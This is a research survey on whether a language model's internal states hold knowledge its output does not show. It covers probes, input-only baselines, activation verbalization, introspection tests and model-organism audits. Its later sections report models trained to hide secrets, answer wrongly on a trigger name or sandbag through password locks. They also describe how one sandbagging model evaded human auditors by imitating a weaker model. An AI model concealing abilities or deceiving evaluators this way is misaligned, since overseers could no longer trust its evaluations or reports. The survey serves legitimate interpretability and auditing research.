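The baseline in this experiment is the target's own output, so the results do not show how well another person or model could have ranked the answers. The probe also had the advantage over the external scores of learning from labelled answers. It was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and about 200 more questions were used to choose the best layer. The three external scores were computed directly from the model's probabilities, without fitting anything to labelled answers.

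Verification probability is itself a kind of probe. A model uses its final internal state to compute a raw score, or *logit*, for each token, then converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between the logits for "correct" and "incorrect" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, just like the output of a linear probe. These weights come from the model's original training, though, while the probe's weights come from 4,000 labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues also tried their probe on states from the verification prompt and found similar performance, so the difference in prompts does not explain the gap. The remaining differences are how the weights were trained and which layer was used.

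An evaluator could train the external predictor too, most simply by fitting a logistic regression on the three external scores and the answer's length, using the same labelled answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a similar baseline, a regression on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence and its verification score. A separate control uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer. Getting enough labels would not be a serious obstacle, since Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe performed nearly as well when trained on half of the questions.

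Fine-tuning the target model to verify answers would be a stronger option, but it would make the distinction between external and internal less clear. Anyone can see the resulting probabilities, yet the training could work by bringing information from the middle layers to the output. If fine-tuning closed the gap, that would show that the model can learn to display the knowledge, not that the original model had displayed it.

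The text of the candidate answers may also have helped the probe. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question gets all eight pairs right without any knowledge of buses. The same rule would help with questions about married couples who share a surname. The probe could also have learned a shortcut in training, because every correct answer exactly matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd answers. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test also used the dataset's wording. A classifier trained on the same labels, with only the text of the question and candidate as input, would show how well such cues alone can rank the answers.

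### What a second model's probe would show

A second model could read the same questions and candidate answers, and a probe could be trained on its internal states using the same labels. For this claim, the result would need careful interpretation, because both models can store the same fact.

If a probe on Mistral's internal states ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own states did, Gemma might still have hidden knowledge. Both models could have learned from similar text that the Volvo B58 is a bus. But both probes might instead rely on how plausible a name looks. An evaluator could test this by also probing a much smaller model that stores few facts. If that probe ranked the answers equally well, the probe on Gemma would be weak evidence that Gemma had stored the correct ones.

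A worse result for the second model would suggest that the target's states contain something specific to the target, if the training was fair. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately trained on questions the target answered correctly, so that its states were likely to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second model may not know those facts, in which case its probe would learn from examples with little useful signal. A fair comparison would use training questions that both models answer correctly.

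The second model might also do better, most likely because it knows more. In that case, the target would have no privileged access to the truth of these answers, and an evaluator could grade them without reading the target's states. The target could still know more than it shows, because that depends on how its states compare with its own output.

Ashuach and colleagues come closest to this test. They found a small advantage for the target on factual questions, but their probes saw only the question and predicted whether the target would answer correctly. A model can represent that it is likely to fail without representing the right answer.

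### Verification by output and by probe

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared a trained probe with the model's own verification score on a different task. They gave models a set of premises and a possible conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

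Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The table gives each model's accuracy when it could choose only between the two words, and the AUC of the margin and the probe.

| Model | Accuracy of answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Probe's advantage |
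|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden in the smallest model was therefore already in its output probabilities. The model's margin was above zero in every case, and subtracting the same constant from each margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This correction would not have narrowed the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared rankings, which don't change when every score is lowered by the same amount.

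The probe's relative advantage over the margin is about 9% for the smallest model and under 1% for the largest, compared with 14% to 57% in the factual experiment. The measures differ, since K compares answers within a question and this AUC pools different problems. The tasks also differ, since a logic problem contains everything the model needs, whereas a question about a spouse requires a stored fact, which may reach the output less reliably.

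The gap can be larger even on problems that contain all the information. In a second task, the smallest model had to check where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six moves, neither did much better than guessing, which suggests that the model had not worked out the answer.

These experiments also tested two ways to improve verification without a probe. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy to about 81%, but the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Worked examples might therefore barely improve the rankings in the factual experiment. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. Gekhman and colleagues had their models verify each answer immediately, so a score from verification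 after extended reasoning would be a natural external score to add.

A probe on the states of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini reached an AUC of 0.990 on the same logic problems, higher than the probe on Qwen3-0.6B's own states. Qwen3-0.6B's states still contained information that its output did not show, but that information was not exclusive to that model.

When models had to write conclusions themselves, a simple outside predictor beat the probe. Villuri and colleagues trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4B model, with two stronger models judging correctness under a strict standard, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe picked a correct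 answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions, and a selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line did so on 35. Random choice would have averaged 23. Unfinished answers should matter less in the factual experiment, which used short names, but these results show why it needs a trained text baseline.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes were more accurate than the models' answers across two model families. Probes on the internal states also predicted which option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy. But as the smallest Qwen model shows, a probe can be much more accurate than a model's answers even when the model's output probabilities contain much of the same information.

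### Stored facts that the right prompt can bring out

Researchers who cannot read a model's internal states can still vary how they ask it for a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used this approach to study 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which are far larger than the models tested in *Inside-Out*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. They counted it as *known* if the model could answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

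GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through internal states.

The definitions account for some of the difference between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it passed each test or question independently 90% of the time, it would appear to encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Real failures are more systematic and are concentrated among obscure facts and reversed questions, even though models recognise the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests as well as they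 do for direct ones. This pattern supports the view that recall is a real bottleneck.

Other work also suggests that better recall could shrink the gap. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning gives models access to correct answers that are otherwise practically out of reach, even for questions that need no logical steps. However, a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to give a wrong final answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, models do not reason about stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can improve this. The 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* came from a prompt that asked for the answer alone, so "never sampled" applies only to that kind of prompt.

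Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point at which models lose the correct answer. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters to see whether, in the middle layers, the first token of the correct answer stood out from the first tokens of other answers to the same kind of question. They read the layers with three methods, including a trained probe, which they checked against a version trained on random labels. In a substantial share of failures, the correct token was readable in the middle layers, but the model output a different one.

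Increasing the correct token's support in the final state to a level typical of successful answers made most models produce the right first token in most of these failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A model may therefore have enough information to favour the beginning of a name but not to produce the rest, and evidence about a first token is weaker than a correct ranking of complete answers.

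*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of this kind rarely check what a model saw in training. This check would help interpret the unsampled answers in *Inside-Out*. If the probe ranked the right spouse first only for couples mentioned in the training text, the model had probably stored the fact. If it did equally well for couples who never appeared there, it must have been possible to infer the answer from the names themselves.

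## Controls that see only the input text

An *input-only baseline* is an outside predictor that sees only the text given to the target. It checks for shortcuts such as guessing a spouse from the names alone. If it does as well as a method that reads the target's internal states, the test cannot show that the method needed those states.

If a control that sees only the input text scores as well as a method that reads the model's internals, the method's score is not evidence that it used those internals. It may still have used them, but the evaluator needs a test that cannot be solved from the text alone.

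### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

An older control addresses a different concern, that a probe may memorise its labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to pair "walk" with the label "verb" without using any grammatical information from the language model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels as well. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has probably memorised them. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between the two scores:

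selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the arbitrary ones, while a small probe scores 96% and 71%. The small probe is almost as accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern for parts of speech, where linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the states contain the information.

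Two later papers questioned the control. Pimentel and colleagues objected that its arbitrary task is too unlike language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that the score on arbitrary labels depends only on the probe. The score dropped substantially when the states came from a random model instead of a trained one, so it also depends on the states.

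A control with random labels can't replace an input-only baseline. In the trivia example, a probe trained on random labels would be right about 50% of the time on new questions, so the real probe's 75% would give it a selectivity of 25 points. But the rule "science right, history wrong" also scores 75%, so that selectivity doesn't show that the probe detects anything beyond the question's topic.

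Shuffling labels within groups can catch a shortcut that the evaluator already suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict success from states at different positions. Such a probe could do well by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves that rate. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position. In the trivia example, shuffling within science and within history would leave the control probe at 75%, and selectivity would fall to zero. An input-only baseline can also detect shortcuts that the evaluator did not suspect.

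### Turning internal states into text

A probe can only predict the labels it learned. *Activation verbalization* aims to describe internal states in ordinary language. A second language model, the *verbalizer*, receives the target's states in place of some of its own and answers questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the answers contain anything beyond the target's input. (They are a different team from Li, Guo and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own computations.)

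Suppose the target is given the fragment "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and a researcher wants to know which country it associates with the dish. With Patchscopes, the researcher saves the target's state for the last token. The verbalizer then processes a prompt such as "The country of origin for x", with the saved state in place of its own state for "x", and continues the sentence. Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) gives the verbalizer the target's states for every token in the fragment, and requires fine-tuning the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

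The researchers used six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalization, on topics such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the baseline, they gave the same model the fragment and the question as plain text, with no saved states. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Target and verbalizer | Patchscopes | LIT | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
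| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The averages count each set equally, though the smallest has 36 questions and the largest 1,344. For Llama, LIT was significantly better than prompting on the two largest sets, both about athletes. Weighted by number of questions, LIT leads for Llama, at 0.71 against 0.66, and prompting leads for Ministral, at 0.69 against 0.66. LIT may have benefited from the marking, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. Its verbalizer had trained on a question-answering dataset, while an ordinary chat model often takes longer to give its answer.

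Because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, plain prompting amounts to prompting the target itself. This baseline therefore measures the knowledge the target displays, and a tool that reveals hidden knowledge would have to outperform it. Using a different model as the verbalizer did not help. When Ministral verbalized Llama's states, LIT's accuracy on the six sets was between 0 and 0.20, though the researchers acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

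Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues then asked whether a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input alone. They trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from the target model's states. With the states for all tokens, the reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match in words and phrases. With only the last token's state, the best score was 13. The phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure but names the wrong stadium.

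An ordinary Llama model that read the full reconstructions answered with an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT. It scored about 0.3 when it read the poorer reconstructions, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the verbalizer, and the researchers counted it as correct if any attempt contained the answer. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 with a single attempt. The states preserve enough of the text to answer these questions, although this does not prove that the verbalizers work by recovering the text.

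### When the two models know different facts

A better test uses facts that the target was trained on and the verbalizer was not. The researchers invented 72 people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other preferences, and fine-tuned only the target on hundreds of biographies and interviews for each person. The verbalizer then received the target's states for "My name is" followed by a person's name. The table shows how often each method named the right country for three versions of the facts, with Llama as both target and verbalizer.

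| Facts the target learned | Example | Plain prompting | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible for the name | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Entirely made up | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT seems to have guessed the country from the name rather than read it from the target's memory. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, LIT gave the country in the plausible version 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. On the plausible facts, LIT was right twice as often as plain prompting, but the prompted model tended to give long or evasive replies, which the marking penalised. When an input-only baseline is this poor, beating it is weak evidence that a method reads the target's memory.

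The shuffled facts also show why a baseline needs as many attempts as the method it is compared with. Patchscopes gave the right favourite sport for 24% of people and the right board game for 27%, counting an answer as right if any attempt was correct. An ordinary Llama model, prompted 32 times without any internal states and scored the same way, got 19% on both.

In the reverse test, the researchers taught made-up facts to the verbalizer and gave it states from a target that had never seen those facts. A verbalizer that reported only what the target knew would have scored zero. Across the six attributes, LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When the target had also learned the facts, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

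This is strong evidence that these verbalizers substitute their own knowledge. It is less clear how much of the target's knowledge they missed, because the states may have contained little of it. A model that has read only "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not retrieve his favourite drink until someone asks. A probe on the target's states averaged only 0.25 on new people, with up to ten possible answers per attribute. Future tests should first confirm that the states contain the facts, and should include larger models, since both models here had eight billion parameters.

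### Labels made from a model's own states

The input text can also explain a target model's apparent success at predicting something about itself. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had models predict labels made from their own internal states. They trained a probe on a model's states to separate acceptable actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her, from unacceptable ones, such as telling her that you hate her. They used the probe to score new sentences and split them into two groups by score. They then showed the model examples of sentences with their group labels and asked it to label more. They took success as evidence that models can monitor their internal states.

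Singh and colleagues point out that the model could solve this task by detecting that one group contains good deeds and the other bad ones. To remove this cue, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe's score still depends on the model's states but no longer matches anything a reader would recognise. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

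This shows that the earlier success depended on meaning, but it is weaker evidence that the models cannot read their own states. An arbitrary direction is hard to learn from examples. The prompts held at most 499 examples, while each of Llama 8B's states contains 4,096 numbers. Singh and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating the test with enough examples on a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and they got a similar result. A classifier trained on the states themselves, with the same examples, would show whether a predictor with full access could do the task.

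Ji-An and colleagues also made labels from *principal components*, the directions along which a model's states vary most. Singh and colleagues built an input-only baseline for these labels by training a classifier on *input embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any processing. They averaged the embeddings over each sentence, so the classifier had information about which tokens occurred but not their order. With 100 to 400 training examples, it matched or beat the model's own predictions from the same number of examples in the prompt.

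### Predicting which belief will dominate

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used labels that seem harder to guess from the text. They gave models prompts that contradict a stored fact, such as a claim, attributed to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, that Fiat made the Infiniti QX. The model has stored the correct answer, Nissan. To measure how strongly each answer was present, they applied Patchscopes to the model's states at every layer and every step of its reply:

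belief dominance of an answer = (number of states whose verbalized text contains the answer) / (number of all states)

They sorted the values into three levels, gave the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the level for new prompts. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the same levels from the input embeddings of just two names. One classifier used the subject and the claimed answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other used the stored answer and the claimed one (Nissan and Fiat). Neither received the rest of the prompt, so neither had any sign of a conflict.

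| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, claimed answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, claimed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier on subject and claimed answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on stored and claimed answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every case. On a test set with equal numbers of each level, where guessing gives 0.33, the models scored 0.39 to 0.47 and the classifiers 0.48 to 0.54. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more easily.

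However, the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the comparison does not show that an outsider could have done as well with 30. This matters if the claim is about learning from a fixed number of examples. The comparison does show that two names carry enough information to match the models' accuracy, so this accuracy does not establish privileged access. The labels may also be noisy. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran Patchscopes on Llama in a different order on their processors, its average accuracy changed from 0.38 to 0.49. Noise of that size would limit any predictor's accuracy.

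### Second-order computation

In addition to a report that no outsider could match, Singh and colleagues require *second-order computation*, which means that the report must come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal states to do so, but nobody would call that introspection.

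They illustrate the difference with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a state are unusually large. If tampering makes the numbers large, the rule detects it reliably, which someone who sees only the text cannot do. But the rule does not represent the state as a state. Self-simulation does not meet the standard for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest some signs that would be evidence for it. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should also use it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt. The representation should still track the abnormality itself when a cue like large numbers is misleading.

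This requirement concerns what counts as introspection, and many claims of hidden knowledge do not depend on it. An auditor who only wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model could use the simple rule, as long as it worked. The requirement becomes important if the auditor wants to trust the model's reports about states for which nobody has checked the reports' accuracy.

### Altered states and misleading prompts

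Some experiments rule out input-only prediction by design. Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic added a direction representing a concept to a Claude model's internal states and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". The prompt was the same with or without the alteration, so nobody could tell from the prompt alone whether the states had been altered. Claude detected some of the alterations and rarely reported one that had not happened.

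Singh and colleagues object that an altered state is also an unusual one, so Lindsey's experiment cannot show whether the model detected the alteration or the unusualness. They added a condition, called "gaslight", in which the prompt alone makes the model's situation unusual and the researchers do not alter its internal states. For example, the prompt might tell the model that it is obsessed with poetry and that everything it wants to say relates to poetry. They used open-weight models because outsiders cannot alter the internal states of the Claude model that Lindsey tested.

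When the models could report only an injected thought or no injection, several often reported an injection when there was only a misleading prompt. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 11% of the trials with a real injection, and 49% of the trials with a misleading prompt.

The researchers then let the models say that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's answers under one wording of the instructions.

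| What the researchers did | Model reports no intervention | Model reports altered states | Model reports a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Altered its internal states | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Gave it a misleading prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model reported altered states more than twice as often after a real alteration as after a misleading prompt, so its answers carry some information about what happened. But after a real alteration it was almost as likely to name the prompt as the cause. With the other wording it performed near chance. The results favour the models because the researchers chose the layer and strength of alteration at which each did best.

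The experiment shows that success in the two-way test does not prove that a model can recognise tampering with its states, though models may still be capable of this. Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to separate the two cases. They also say that passing their test would not establish second-order computation, because a model might pass by using another simple cue.

### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

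Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can control their internal states. Their method resembles neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers showed a model sentences with labels computed from its internal states, then told it to write a new sentence that matched one of the labels. The probe's score moved toward that label. But Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can achieve this by writing about a kind act.

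They say that a model has *strict privileged access* to a quantity if it meets two conditions:

1. An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity.
2. The model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it.

Unlike the definition by Song and colleagues, this one doesn't limit the observer's computing power, but it gives the observer only the text.

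To meet these conditions, Aoki and colleagues told a model to maximise a score while repeating the same sentence in every reply. After each reply, they showed the model a score from 0 to 100 without explaining it. In some sessions the score rose when a probe on the model's states gave a more positive reading, in others it rose when the reading was more negative, and in a control condition it was random. Each session had 50 rounds. The researchers then compared the two kinds of reward by the probe's output and by the model's own judgement of whether the sentence was positive.

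Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with sentences about sentiment, ethics and factual truth, at five depths in each model. Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Most of these involved sentiment or the smallest Qwen model, and all the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation of the probe's output. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations did not help, with 38 of 120 comparisons significant. They conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

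Forty-five significant results are too many to attribute to chance, because the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the effect might not require control over internal states, because the model also reads the scores as text. If the probe rates a sentence as fairly positive, the scores will be high in a session that rewards positive states and low in one that rewards negative states. Reading "Score: 80" dozens of times may make the model's states more positive, much as praise would. An experimenter could test this by replaying the scores from one session in another, where they no longer depend on the model's states. If the difference remained, the text of the scores would be enough to explain it.

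### Where the critics agree, and replies to them

Both groups of critics reject the evidence from Ji-An and colleagues because the text reveals what the labels mean, but they differ on what a positive result would establish. Aoki and colleagues would count success in their task as evidence that a model can use privileged access to control its states. Singh and colleagues would agree that the model has privileged access but would still ask whether it represents its own states or has only found a response that raises the score.

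Two papers make different claims about Lindsey's work because they discuss different experiments. Singh and colleagues say that detecting an injected concept requires privileged access. Aoki and colleagues say that privileged access was not required when Lindsey told models to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence, since the prompt names the word.

Ji-An and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They tested principal components that explain less of the variation in a model's states, because these have no obvious meaning for the model to infer from the text. Singh and colleagues report that their input-only classifiers gave similar results for the first component and for others. In another experiment, Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence, and the probe's score still changed. Aoki and colleagues respond that the states may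 reflect whether the model was about to write a kind or an unkind reply.

Singh and colleagues had help from some of the researchers whose work they criticise. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and Mor Geva shared the data from the belief experiment and helped refine the paper's main claims, and Lindsey gave feedback. The acknowledgements do not indicate whether any of them accept the paper's conclusions.

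## Tests on models with known secrets, and audits of released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to infer what the target model knew. They can instead train a model to keep a particular secret, to answer wrongly in certain circumstances, or to perform below its ability. They then know what the model is concealing and can score any predictor against it, whether the predictor uses the model's internal states or only its text. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

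A planted secret can also make the outside baseline easier to interpret. If the researchers choose the secret arbitrarily, general knowledge does little to help an outsider guess it, just as nobody could guess the random weights in the condo experiment.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model learned to call a sum correct in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They trained eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

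The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, to see whether a probe would follow the truth or the false answer. They measured how much of the difference between the two a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − AUC of Bob's answers) / (AUC of Alice's answers − AUC of Bob's answers)

In practice, the researchers estimated both reference points with probes on the final layer, which gave similar results to the models' own answers. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the two points. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%. Its AUC in that test was 0.79, and the reference points were 0.53 and 0.87.

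An outsider could do better than that by replacing "Bob" with "Alice" in the prompt. This would give an AUC of about 0.87 without reading any internal states, because the upper reference point is roughly what the same model achieves when the prompt names Alice. A real auditor would seldom know which word to change, but the example shows that a small change to the prompt can be enough to reveal a planted secret.

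Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the model's typical internal states on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual states. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. A program that flagged any unfamiliar name in the prompt would have an AUC of 1. The study's main results include no text-only predictor for either task.

Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different errors. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional method would directly measure what the probe adds to those sources.

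### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared outside and inside methods on three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gave advice that fit the user's gender. Each learned to use its secret without revealing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret, given what kind of secret it was.

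In the baseline, the auditor received one prompt and the target's reply. In the inside conditions, it also received words or feature descriptions extracted from the target's internal states. On ordinary prompts, this information raised its success rate in most cases. The same kind of information did not help when it came from the original model, which had not yet learned the secret. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This comparison is a good control because both models processed the same text, and it suggests that the useful information came from what the target had learned.

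When the researchers asked about the secret directly, the target often refused, so the auditor learned nothing from its reply. Reading internal states still helped, except with the secret word, on which no method worked well. Two outside methods did much better on the encoded instruction and the user's gender, each with success rates above 90%. In one, the researchers wrote the first few words of the target's reply and let the target continue. In the other, they had the target continue the user's side of the conversation.

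The researchers tuned the settings of both outside and inside methods on separate validation data, but the outside methods obtained a new reply from the target, while the inside methods read its states during the original exchange. A model that refuses to answer may never retrieve its secret, leaving the inside methods nothing to read. A fairer test would also read the states while the target continues the prepared reply. In any case, a secret that a model reveals in more than 90% of attempts is displayed knowledge for anyone who can use these methods.

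### Detecting deception from text and from internal states

Researchers can estimate the value of internal access more simply by comparing a probe with a text classifier. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does this with honest and deceptive replies. The probe uses the target model's internal state at the last token of the reply, while the text classifier uses word frequencies and gives more weight to rarer words. The boost from internal access is the probe's score minus the classifier's.

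A word-frequency classifier can catch obvious shortcuts, such as particular phrases that appear in deceptive replies. But it ignores word order and cannot detect contradictions between sentences, so a good deal of the boost may come from evidence that a language model could have found in the transcript.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from comparisons of probes with stronger readers. In several studies, probes matched or outperformed monitors that read only text. The tasks included predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be safe, and detecting models that respond to an unsafe request with a deliberately false answer. *Telling FIBS* also reports highly effective probes for models with hidden goals, where earlier researchers had found probes ineffective. The failure of one probe is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal states contain nothing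 useful.

How well the outside reader does also depends on which text it sees. The 13 trained models in *Did you lie?* (2026) reason openly about their hidden behaviour before answering, then deny it in the answer. An outside reader that sees the reasoning can find the truth there instead of having to detect a lie from the answers alone. An evaluator who withholds the reasoning could therefore overstate how much a probe adds.

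A probe can detect deception without reading the target's states. *AgentDecept* (2026) took text records of Google's Gemini models carrying out tasks with software tools, ran them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that model's states. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, so the text must have contained signs of falsification.

The same experiment shows why a high AUC may not be enough in practice. The probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to 1%. A comparison between inside and outside methods should also report how many cases each catches at a false-alarm rate that an auditor could accept.

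### A contest over deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect it. The lead researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, so the researchers could supply the password to verify that the ability was still there. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to cause false alarms. A blue team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes, and it had a small model known to be benign for comparison.

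The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and at 25% for Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the comparison model, padded to appear larger. The blue team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected a larger model to do better.

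The probes gave a better indication for Cedar. The blue team had trained them to distinguish a model's states when it plays an honest character from its states when it plays a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers found that its scores were lower when they supplied the password. The difference remained after they controlled for whether the answers were correct, so the probe was detecting more than errors that anyone could have found by checking the answers. This is fairly strong evidence that internal access revealed something the team's extensive reading and prompting had missed.

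The probes did not detect Oak, however, and they raised false alarms when Oak or the benign model Baobab used double negatives. The blue team could see what caused these alarms but could not reliably correct for them. It did not trust the probes enough to base its verdicts on them.

The game did not compare inside and outside methods evenly. One team used both, so neither has a separate score, and most of the first-phase predictions came from varying the prompts. The rules also let the red team train its models against outside methods like those it expected the blue team to use, but not against methods that read internal states. This represents a developer who keeps methods that read internal states out of training, but it also gave the probes an advantage.

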